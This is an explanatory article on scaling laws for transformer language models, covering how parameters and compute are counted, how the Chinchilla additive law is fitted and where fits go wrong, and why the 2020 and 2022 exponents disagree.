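# Scaling laws for transformer loss across depth, width, sparsity and feed-forward size

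## What the laws predict and the quantities they use

Scaling laws for language models are formulas that estimate a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out that developers can usually train a very large model only once, so they fit a law to many smaller runs and use it to plan the large one. The best-known laws measure size by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Two models with the same number of parameters can still be built very differently. One may have many narrow layers and the other a few wide ones, or one may use all its parameters on every word while the other, a sparse model, uses a small fraction. Fewer laws account for these features. It remains an open question whether the exponents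 in those laws, which govern how fast loss falls as a model grows, hold for sparse models and for models not used in the fit.

All these laws predict the pre-training loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln p. The average over held-out text is the cross-entropy per token, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and lower is better. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 13.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss instead of a held-out set, which estimates the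 same quantity as long as no text is repeated during training.

Losses are comparable only between models that tokenize text the same way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, warn that the scale constants in their law depend on the vocabulary and so have no fundamental meaning. They don't give this warning about the exponents, which is partly why exponents get most of the attention.

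### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that these laws describe. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector of m numbers for each vocabulary entry, where m is the width. The vector then passes through ℓ layers, where ℓ is the depth, and each layer adds another vector of m numbers to it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

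A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text. Three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with the keys at earlier positions, averages the values there with most weight on the closest matches, and sends the result through a fourth matrix. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector to a longer inner vector, a simple non-linear function acts on every entry, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the model width m. The expansion ratio r is the inner length divided by m. Vaswani and colleagues used a width of 512 and an inner length of 2,048, so r = 4. Ratios between 2 and 4 are still the norm, according to *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (Liao, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

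### Counting parameters

In the standard design the four attention matrices are each m × m, which makes 4m² parameters. The two feed-forward matrices have m × rm entries each, which makes 2rm². A layer therefore has about (4 + 2r)m² parameters, leaving out biases and normalisation constants, which grow only in proportion to m. With r = 4 that is 12m², two thirds of it in the feed-forward block, and the whole stack has

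N ≈ 12ℓm²

Many recent models use a gated feed-forward block, which multiplies two expanded vectors together entry by entry before shrinking the result. This takes three matrices, so the block has 3rm² parameters, and the parameter count for a given expansion ratio r depends on whether the block is gated. To keep parameters and computation level, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) reduces the inner length to two-thirds, so an r of 4 becomes 8/3 and the block still has 8m² parameters. The standard layer in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, is gated but keeps r = 4. That layer has 16m² parameters in total, and attention's share drops from a third to a quarter.

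The formula makes N proportional to depth times width squared, so quadrupling the depth while halving the width does not change N. For example, models with 96 layers of width 512, 24 layers of width 1,024, and 6 layers of width 2,048 each have 301,989,888 parameters by the formula. Their aspect ratios (width divided by depth) are about 5, 43 and 341.

The formula leaves out the vocabulary embeddings. With the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, and separate matrices for input and output, the embeddings add 2 × 50,257 × m parameters. This is about 51 million for the 96-layer model, 103 million for the 24-layer model and 206 million for the 6-layer model, which brings the totals to 353, 405 and 508 million. Some models, including the original transformer, share one matrix between input and output, which halves the addition. The three models are therefore the same size only if embeddings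 are excluded, and researchers have differed on whether to count them. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the trend of loss against size looked cleaner that way. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, recommend counting all parameters. They show that at a fixed aspect ratio the embeddings grow only as the cube root of the remaining parameters. In the family of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, embedding and non-embedding parameters would be equal at about 10 million each, and in large models the embeddings add little to the total.

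The effect of miscounting parameters depends on the form of the error. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recomputed the sizes of Hoffmann's 50 models from the published layer dimensions. The standard formula gave a different size from the reported one for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most, yet the fitted constants barely changed. Algebra explains most of this. If every count is off by the same factor c, a term A/N^α keeps its exponent, and only the coefficient A changes, by a factor of c^α. Adding a constant to every count does change the fitted exponent, because 40 million extra parameters nearly double the size of the smallest model but are negligible in the largest. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted amounts up to that size, the exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or excluding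 embeddings produces an error of roughly this additive form.

### Counting training compute

In a forward pass each parameter of a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, needs two matrix products for every forward one. That makes six operations per parameter per token, hence the rule

C ≈ 6ND

where D is the number of training tokens. Training a 302-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

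The rule counts only operations that involve parameters, and it assumes that every parameter takes part in them. It therefore omits comparing queries with keys and averaging the values, which use no parameters but require more compute as the context, the stretch of text that the model reads at once, gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that these operations increase the compute by a fraction of context/(12m), which they could safely ignore because the width m of their models was mostly much larger than a twelfth of the context. The rule also overcounts the embedding matrix at the input, a lookup table that requires almost no compute, though it has as many parameters as the output matrix, which requires the full six operations per parameter.

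For ordinary shapes the errors are small. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with an itemised count for six models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with aspect ratios between about 50 and 90, and got ratios from 0.99 to 1.10. For the three models above, with a context of 2,048 tokens, the attention term and the output matrix give the following:

| Layers × width | Total parameters | Operations per token, 6 × total | Operations per token, itemised | Ratio |
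|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 512 | 353 million | 2.12 billion | 2.57 billion | 1.21 |
| 24 × 1,024 | 405 million | 2.43 billion | 2.42 billion | 1.00 |
| 6 × 2,048 | 508 million | 3.05 billion | 2.58 billion | 0.85 |

The rule is nearly exact for the middle shape, but too high for one of the extreme shapes and too low for the other. With non-embedding parameters, it gives 1.81 billion for all three, which is too low by a quarter or more in every case. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80. They found the rule too crude for the extremes and wrote their own counting function. They plot the ratio of their count to the rule's on a scale from 0.8 to 1.5. Errors of that size matter in studies that aim to compare deep and wide models at equal compute.

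### Dense and sparse models

The three example models are dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter in the layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Suppose the 24-layer model has eight experts per layer, each as large as the original feed-forward block, and each token uses one expert per layer. Each layer then has 4m² attention parameters and 64m² expert parameters. The model has about 1.71 billion parameters outside its embeddings, which is its total count, but each token still uses only 302 million, which is its active count. Training compute scales with the active count, so this model needs about as much compute per token as the dense one, but its memory use scales with the total count.

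Large current models use only a small share of their parameters on any given token, about 3 to 5% in the models below. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, one with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters and the other with 284 billion and 13 billion. The *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with 16 of 896 experts chosen per token and two more that all tokens share. Sparsity generally means the unused share, though papers disagree on whether to count experts or parameters. Other kinds of sparse model set individual weights or activations to zero.

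### The additive law

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form from which much later work starts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on D tokens. The five constants E, A, B, α and β all come from fitting.

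The coefficients A and B set how large each term is, and the exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks. With α = 1/3, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained, eight times as many parameters halve the size term. A better architecture could lower A or raise α. Lowering A by 10% makes the size term 10% smaller at every scale, the same reduction as adding about 37% more parameters. Raising α helps more as the model grows. Over a thousandfold increase in N, an exponent of 0.30 shrinks the term to 12.6% of its starting value and an exponent of 0.35 shrinks it to 8.9%. Over a tenfold increase, the figures are 50% and 45%, a difference that is much harder to measure in small experiments.

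The exponents also determine how to divide a fixed amount of compute C between parameters N and tokens D. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate if α and β are equal, and parameters should grow faster if α is smaller than β.

Depth, width and expansion ratio affect the law's prediction only through N. The 96 × 512, 24 × 1,024 and 6 × 2,048 models therefore all have the same predicted loss for any given D, E + A/(302 million)^α + B/D^β. If N includes embeddings, the 6-layer model has the lowest predicted loss, with a size term 11% below that of the 96-layer model at α = 1/3, but only because its vocabulary vectors are longer.

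A formula's failure to account for shape can go unnoticed when every model in a study has the same aspect ratio a. Then ℓ = m/a and N = 12m³/a, so depth, width and parameter count all rise together, and a formula in any one of them fits as well as a formula in the others. McLeish and colleagues plotted width against depth for models from earlier scaling studies and from industry, and most of them lie along a single line.

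### Four kinds of held-out test

The error on models left out of the fit is a better test of a scaling law, because a good fit to the models used to derive it is weak evidence. How strongly a small error supports the law depends on how the left-out models differ from those used in the fit.

The mildest test of a scaling law is whether its curve continues to larger models of the same family, with the same data and training recipe and a similar aspect ratio. McLeish and colleagues fitted a law to their models below 1.8 billion parameters and predicted those above with a relative error of 0.63%. Their model sizes cluster around 50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, so they extrapolated by about a factor of two. A developer planning a flagship model may need to extrapolate by a factor of a hundred.

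Loss is harder to predict for model shapes that were not used in the fit. One could fit a law to models with aspect ratios near 43 and then use it to predict the loss of the 96 × 512 and 6 × 2,048 models. The error of a law in N alone would equal the effect of shape on loss. A law with separate terms for depth and width might succeed if the fitted models varied enough to separate the two. McLeish and colleagues also refitted their law with each shape left out in turn, but they report how much the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changed, which measures the stability of the fit and not its error on the missing shape.

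The additive law does not specify which parameters N should count in a sparse model, so it cannot by itself predict loss at an unseen level of sparsity. For the eight-expert model above, N could be the 302 million active parameters or all 1.71 billion. Using the active count assumes that the seven idle experts in each layer contribute nothing, while using the total assumes that they contribute as much as parameters in constant use. A law for sparse models needs a rule between these extremes, which can be tested by fitting it at, say, 8 and 16 experts and checking whether it still predicts loss accurately at 896.

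The hardest test of a scaling law is predicting the loss of a different design. The hourglass transformers of Liao and colleagues replace the usual feed-forward block with a stack of smaller blocks that compress the vector before expanding it, so ℓ, m and r don't naturally describe them. *DeepSeek-V4* changes the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters). Few people would expect a law to predict the loss of such a model without adjustment. A weaker test keeps the exponents and refits only the coefficients on a few small runs of the new design. If that works, the old law is still useful for planning. If the exponents have changed too, the forecast for the large model will be wrong even if the refitted curve closely matches the small runs.

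## How the exponents are estimated from training runs

Researchers estimate the exponents of a scaling law by training a set of models and searching for the constants that make the formula best fit the measured losses. Computers do this search in practice, but a case with three models is easy to solve by hand and shows how much small errors matter.

### A fit by hand

In a hypothetical example, three models with 10⁷, 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters each train on so much text that the data term of the additive law is negligible, which leaves L = E + A/N^α. Their losses are 3.80, 2.80 and 2.30. Subtracting each loss from the one before removes E and leaves drops of 1.00 and 0.50. Every tenfold increase in N divides the size term, and therefore the drops, by 10^α, so 10^α = 2 and α = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301. If the pattern continues, the later drops are 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 0.50, so the irreducible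 loss E is 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80. The coefficient A is 256, and the predicted loss at 10¹¹ parameters is 1.80 + 0.125 = 1.925.

Now change the last loss to 2.32. The drops are 1.00 and 0.48, which gives α ≈ 0.319, E ≈ 1.88 and A ≈ 328, and the forecast rises to 1.979. It has moved by 0.054, nearly three times the change in the measurement. Errors of this size are ordinary: Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, put the typical scatter of real runs around a fitted law at 0.01 to 0.05. (Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their predictions, and people now use the name for their law and methods too.)

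### The standard procedure

A real study has more runs than constants, so no choice of constants matches every loss exactly. The usual procedure is:

1. Train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each.
2. Choose a formula, such as the additive law with its five constants.
3. For each run, compute the residual, which is the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the measured loss. A residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high.
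4. Combine the residuals into a single error, for example by squaring them and adding them up.
5. Start from a guess and let a solver adjust the constants until the error stops falling.
6. Repeat from many other guesses and keep the constants with the lowest error.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the additive law this way from a grid of 4,500 starting points, and most later work uses the same method with small variations. For example, *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) draws the starting points at random.

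To be comparable, each run needs a learning-rate schedule that matches its length. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and it falls during training on a schedule that researchers fix in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss gets noticeably worse when the schedule is more than 25% longer than the run. A loss measured halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to end at that point.

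Squaring the residuals makes this a nonlinear least-squares problem, so called because the predictions are not linear in the exponents. The drawback is that a few bad runs can dominate the error. The Huber loss limits their influence. For a residual z and a threshold δ, it equals

z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

A residual of 0.1 counts 100 times as much as one of 0.01 under squared error, but only about 10 times as much under the Huber loss with δ = 0.001. Hoffmann and colleagues chose this threshold because larger values made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly, while smaller values made no difference. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) also reports that 10⁻³ worked best for models of molecules, in a sweep from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. At a loss of 2.5, a threshold of 10⁻³ corresponds to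 only 0.0025 nats. Most residuals in real data are larger, so the fit comes close to minimising absolute errors. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a law where the size and data terms interact, uses δ = 0.05, so its fits are much closer to ordinary least squares.

### Why one starting point is not enough

The error of a scaling law is not a convex function of the constants, so a solver that only moves downhill may not reach the best fit from every starting point. Suppose it starts at A = 1 and α = 2, at the edge of the grid that Hoffmann and colleagues used. For a model with 10⁷ parameters, the size term is then 10⁻¹⁴, and small changes to A or α have no noticeable effect on the prediction. On this plateau, the solver can improve only the other constants. If it starts at α = 0, the size term is the same for every model, so the effects of A and E cannot initially be separated. Even near the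 best fit, a change in one constant can offset a change in another, and *Skaling* describes wide valleys where quite different constants give nearly the same error.

Another difficulty is that the constants differ enormously in scale. With the published Chinchilla values, A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, a small change in α affects the predicted loss at 10⁹ parameters about 8,400 times as much as an equal change in A. That ratio is A ln N. Fitting a = ln A instead of A reduces it to ln N, or about 21, and also keeps A positive. With e = ln E and b = ln B, the prediction becomes

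ln L = ln[exp(e) + exp(a − α ln N) + exp(b − β ln D)]

Fitting the logarithms of large coefficients can make an otherwise impractical fit feasible. According to *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), fitting the coefficients directly would have taken impractically long because the solver's steps were so small.

Restarting improves the odds of finding the best fit but does not guarantee it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) checked the standard procedure with branch and bound, which divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates a lower limit on the error in each box, and discards every box whose limit is above the error of the best fit so far. On four published sets of runs, the standard fits from 3,125 starting points had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. On the set from Meta's Llama 3 models, 32 starting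 points gave a lower error than 3,125. Even when the minimum is found, other fits with almost equal errors can give different forecasts.

Those standard fits used a common software package with its default settings, and a more careful search may do better. *Skaling* used 2,000 restarts and exact derivatives, and its fits were as good as those from CMA-ES, a solver that samples batches of candidate constants instead of using derivatives. Agreement between two such different methods is reassuring but does not prove that either found the minimum.

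### Solvers

The classic least-squares solvers use the Jacobian J, a table with a row for each run and a column for each constant. Each entry is the rate at which that run's prediction changes with that constant. A Gauss–Newton step treats the predictions as linear, with these rates as slopes, and solves the linear problem exactly:

step = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr

Here r is the list of measured losses minus predicted losses. If the last loss in the three-model example changes to 2.32, one step from the first solution (α = 0.301, E = 1.80) gives α = 0.318 and E = 1.880, close to the exact values of 0.319 and 1.877.

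Far from the solution, the linear approximation can be poor and the step can overshoot. The Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a positive number λ to the diagonal of JᵀJ, which shortens the step and turns it towards the direction of steepest descent. The solver lowers λ when a step reduces the error and raises it otherwise.

L-BFGS, the solver that Hoffmann and colleagues used, also handles the Huber loss. It needs only the gradient of the error and estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. It stops when progress becomes small enough, so it may stop too early where the error surface is nearly flat. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* that such an early stop spoiled the original Chinchilla fit.

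Once α and β are fixed, the additive law's prediction is linear in E, A and B. Variable projection therefore searches only over the two exponents and, for each trial pair, uses ordinary linear least squares to find the best values of the other three constants exactly. Czech and colleagues compared this method with a search over all five constants on simulated data. In the five-constant search, the error curved 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as strongly in its most curved direction as in its least curved, compared with about 11 times in the search over exponents alone. They attribute the imbalance mainly to the difference in scale between coefficients and exponents, which fitting logarithms also reduces. Searching two dimensions also allows a finer grid, since 1,024 starting points give 32 values per exponent but only four values per constant if all five vary.

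The exact linear solution requires squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not work with log losses or the Huber loss. The choice of error measure affects the exponents somewhat. On 217 of Hoffmann's runs, Czech and colleagues obtained α = 0.351 and β = 0.459 from squared errors in the loss, and 0.352 and 0.443 from squared errors in its logarithm. A Huber fit gave 0.324 and 0.408.

### Standard errors and the bootstrap

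The Jacobian also gives standard errors. If the formula is correct and the measurement errors are independent with equal variance s², the covariance matrix of the fitted constants is approximately s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors. The usual estimate of s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by the difference between the number of runs and the number of constants. This estimate is unavailable in the three-model example, which has three runs and three constants. If we assume s = 0.02, the standard errors are 0.033 for α, 0.115 for E and 0.072 for the forecast at 10¹¹ parameters. The forecast has a smaller standard error than E because errors in E and in the size term partly cancel.

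An estimated exponent is much less precise when the models are close in size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) derives the variance of an exponent calculated from successive drops in loss, as in the example, and recommends using that exponent only as a starting point for a full fit. For closely spaced models, the variance grows as the inverse fourth power of their spacing on a logarithmic scale. If the three models in the example had 10, 20 and 40 million parameters and followed the same law, the standard error of α would be 0.21, about two thirds of α.

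A bootstrap repeatedly refits the law to new sets of runs, each drawn at random with replacement from the original set, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the fitted constants estimates their uncertainty. This method avoids the linear approximation and the assumption of equal variance, but it relies on the solver succeeding in every refit. If the solver stops early each time, the constants barely change between refits and the estimated uncertainty is far too small.

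Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the additive law to 4,000 such resamples of 240 runs that they had reconstructed from a figure by Hoffmann and colleagues. The standard error was 0.02 for each exponent but 1,293 for the coefficient B, which they estimated at 2,085. These errors are consistent because a large change in B can offset a small change in β. At 10 billion tokens, raising B by 58% cancels an increase of 0.02 in β. Coefficients from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the exponents are the same.

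Neither method accounts for the choice of which runs to include. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the constants in nearly all its fits were sensitive to the range of data, and that confidence intervals should in principle reflect this. The study of chemical models left out all runs on 0.7 and 1.3 billion tokens because they made the fit unstable. Resampling the 21 remaining runs cannot show how much excluding the others changed the exponents.

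### The three Chinchilla approaches

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the best model size, N, grows with compute, C. They estimated the exponent a in N ∝ C^a in three ways.

Approach 1 in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trains models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of training. It smooths the loss curves and picks the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. Fitting a power law to the sizes of these models as a function of compute gives an exponent of a = 0.50.

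Approach 2 used nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, with models of many sizes trained at each. At a given budget, loss is higher for models with too few parameters and for models so large that they train on too little text. A parabola was fitted to loss against the logarithm of the parameter count N at each budget, and its lowest point was taken as the best size. Fitting a power law to the nine best sizes as a function of compute gave an exponent of a = 0.49.

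Approach 3, the fit of the additive law, gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so a = β/(α + β) is about 0.46.

Only Approach 3 estimates α and β separately. Approaches 1 and 2 estimate a, which depends only on the ratio of the exponents, so α = β = 0.2 and α = β = 0.5 both give a = 0.5. Approaches 1 and 2 can show that one architecture has a larger optimal model size than another, but not whether its loss falls faster as it grows. Testing whether architecture changes α therefore requires fitting the loss itself.

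### Bias in the parabola method

Approach 2 is popular because it needs no nonlinear solver, and companies including Meta and DeepSeek have used it. In March 2026 Czech and colleagues showed that it gives wrong estimates even on data without noise. They generated losses from an additive law at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations, with 15 model sizes at each budget, and then applied the method.

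When α and β were both 0.31, the parabolas recovered the correct law. With the published Chinchilla exponents, a was still correct, but the recommended number of tokens at 10²⁴ operations was too low by 0.3% when the model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. With α = 0.46 and β = 0.15, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%.

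The cause is that the valleys are not parabolas. Let w = ln(N/N*), where N* is the best size for the budget, and let P and Q be the size and data terms at that point. Along a line of equal compute, the loss is

L = E + P exp(−αw) + Q exp(βw), with αP = βQ

The w³ term in the expansion of this curve around w = 0 has the coefficient αP(β² − α²)/6, which is zero only if α = β. Otherwise the curve is steeper on one side of its minimum, and the minimum of the fitted parabola shifts towards the gentler side. A wider range of sizes makes the shift larger. The shift multiplies the estimated size by the same factor at every budget, so it changes the multiplier of the power law but not the exponent.

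The estimated exponent is also wrong if the range of sizes is off-centre by an amount that changes with the budget. This is hard to avoid, since researchers don't know the optimum before they run the experiment. Czech and colleagues simulated a range that was centred correctly at the smallest budget and drifted to three times the optimum at the largest. This made the estimate of a wrong even when the exponents were equal. When they were unequal, the error in the recommended number of tokens reached about 35%. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre and drifting ranges in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models.

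One estimate of the practical cost uses individual losses read off a figure in the Llama 3 paper and fitted in several ways. For the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest Llama 3 model, Approach 2 gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than Approach 3 did. If Approach 3 is right, training on the higher count wastes 6.5% of the compute, worth an estimated $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

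This comparison is weaker evidence than the simulations. Nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3, so the 6.5% is a disagreement between two methods, and it is valid only if the additive law holds. Unequal exponents can't explain much of it, because β/α was about 0.97. When the researchers simulated data from the fitted Llama 3 law with a drifting range of sizes, the waste was only 0.2%. The larger gap must come from irregularities in the actual runs. It nearly vanished once they removed off-centre points and budgets whose loss curves were too flat to locate a minimum. The same filtering on the Chinchilla data reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still a substantial disagreement.

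They instead fit the whole law by variable projection. In a test with noisy simulated data, unequal exponents and a drifting range, the largest error in a was 716% for the parabolas, 296% for a five-constant search from a single random start, 44% for the fit that Hoffmann and colleagues described, with logarithms and a grid of starts, and 34% for variable projection. These worst cases are extreme, because the noise ran from 0.05 to 0.2, well above the usual scatter of real runs. With realistic noise, equal exponents and centred ranges, all the methods were unbiased, but the parabola estimates still had roughly eight times the variance of the others. Variable projection is simpler to run than a careful version of Approach 3 and typically about as accurate, so the larger gain comes from replacing the parabolas.

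### Choices that papers leave out

Readers often can't tell how a published exponent was estimated. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which give a quantified law. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 release their measurements or trained models. Fifteen do not define the variables in their equations, including how they count parameters or compute. Most papers that state the number of data points used fewer than 50.

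Many of the papers take logarithms and fit a straight line. Li and colleagues advise against this because it changes the relative weight of errors. If the fit leaves out the irreducible loss, the result can also be badly wrong. For the three models with losses of 3.80, 2.80 and 2.30, a straight line through the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.109 instead of 0.301. The forecast loss at 10¹¹ parameters is then 1.37, far below the irreducible loss of 1.80.

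Li and colleagues then varied one choice at a time on three sets of runs: the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a set from another group, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The solver's starting point had a large effect. On the Chinchilla data, a solver started from the published constants returned almost the same constants, even though the full grid of starting points found a fit with lower error. A researcher who checked the published law this way would wrongly conclude that it was correct. Whether the fit used squared, absolute or Huber errors mattered less than most other choices, but still led to a wide range of recommended model sizes.

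Leaving out the models above about 100 million parameters also greatly changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio was below 18 for budgets above 10²² operations, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. An exponent fitted to a narrow range of designs may likewise reflect the choice of range. Most of the surveyed papers report no meaningful check of their law against other data.

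## Fits on parameter count alone, and why they disagree

Laws that include architecture are usually compared with two earlier laws that use only parameter count and training tokens. Their exponents for model size are 0.076 and 0.34, mostly because the formulas differ. The two studies also differ in how they divide compute between parameters and tokens. Later work traced that difference mainly to how the older study counted parameters and trained its small models.

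### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on WebText2, a collection of 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. Their standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, which makes 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes through the data. For models trained nearly to convergence, they fitted

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³

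Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 at any size. A similar law for limited data has an exponent of 0.095. The same work also combined size and data in one formula, and *Skaling* later merged that formula's interacting terms with the additive law.

The formula has no irreducible loss term, so it predicts that loss falls towards zero as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that loss must level off above zero, because text has some entropy, but they saw no flattening in their data. They calculated that their trends would contradict each other at about 10¹² parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers were highly uncertain.

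"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model has 5.4 times the parameters but trains on only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The 2022 law

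Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. Before rounding, their fit of the additive law was

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

All three of their approaches implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took as much compute as the larger Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Some of that advantage could come from test text leaking into its larger training set, but Chinchilla also did better on most question-answering tasks. The comparison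 is good evidence about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, but it constrains α only weakly, since many pairs of exponents would predict a lower loss for the smaller model.

### Why 0.076 and 0.34 are not comparable

The 2020 exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls, while the 2022 exponent describes only the part that depends on model size. To compare them, take the slope of the additive law on logarithmic axes with unlimited data:

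−d ln L / d ln N = α × (A/N^α) / L

The slope is α times the size term's share of the loss. With the 2022 constants, that share is 50% at 10⁷ parameters, 32% at 10⁸ and 18% at 10⁹, so the slope falls from 0.17 to 0.11 and then to 0.06. It reaches 0.076 at about 400 million parameters, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

A slope that changes this much should look curved on a logarithmic plot, yet they saw a nearly straight line. Their choice to leave out embeddings can explain much of this. Pearce and Song fitted the relation between total and non-embedding parameters in the Chinchilla family as

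N_total = N + 47,491 N^(1/3)

For a model with a million non-embedding parameters, this gives a total of 5.7 million. Doubling N at this size increases the total by much less than a factor of two, so the loss falls more slowly against N than against the total. Putting the relation into the 2022 law gives slopes of 0.08, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.06 at 10⁶, 10⁷, 10⁸ and 10⁹ non-embedding parameters. Embeddings flatten the curve at the small end and the irreducible loss flattens it at the large end, leaving a nearly straight line with a slope near 0.08. This matches 0.076 only roughly, as the two studies used different text and tokenizers.

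Fitting different formulas to the same models isolates the effect of the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* did this for six models from Pythia, a public family trained on 300 billion tokens. Dropping the irreducible loss term from the formula changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times as large.

The same problem affects exponents for loss against compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 for their unadjusted runs, but the additive law implies 0.155 with the 2022 constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published values, attributes the apparent discrepancy to the irreducible loss. When Pearce and Song simulated losses from the additive law at the 2020 study's model sizes, counted only non-embedding compute and fitted the 2020 formula, they got exponents of 0.066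 to 0.069.

### The 2024 refit

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their measurements, but their paper includes a scatter plot of model size against compute, with each run coloured by its loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the plot to a vector file, read each run's size and compute from the position of its point, and matched its colour to the scale. The scale has 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five with unusually high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The remaining 240 gave

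L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The size exponent barely changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366 and the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82.

The original fit had two faults. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13%, or 0.04 nats, at 10¹¹ tokens. The solver also stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look several hundred times smaller. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation.

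Early stopping during the bootstrap also explains why the original fit had such narrow confidence intervals. It gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the slope a in N ∝ C^a. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which makes the interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

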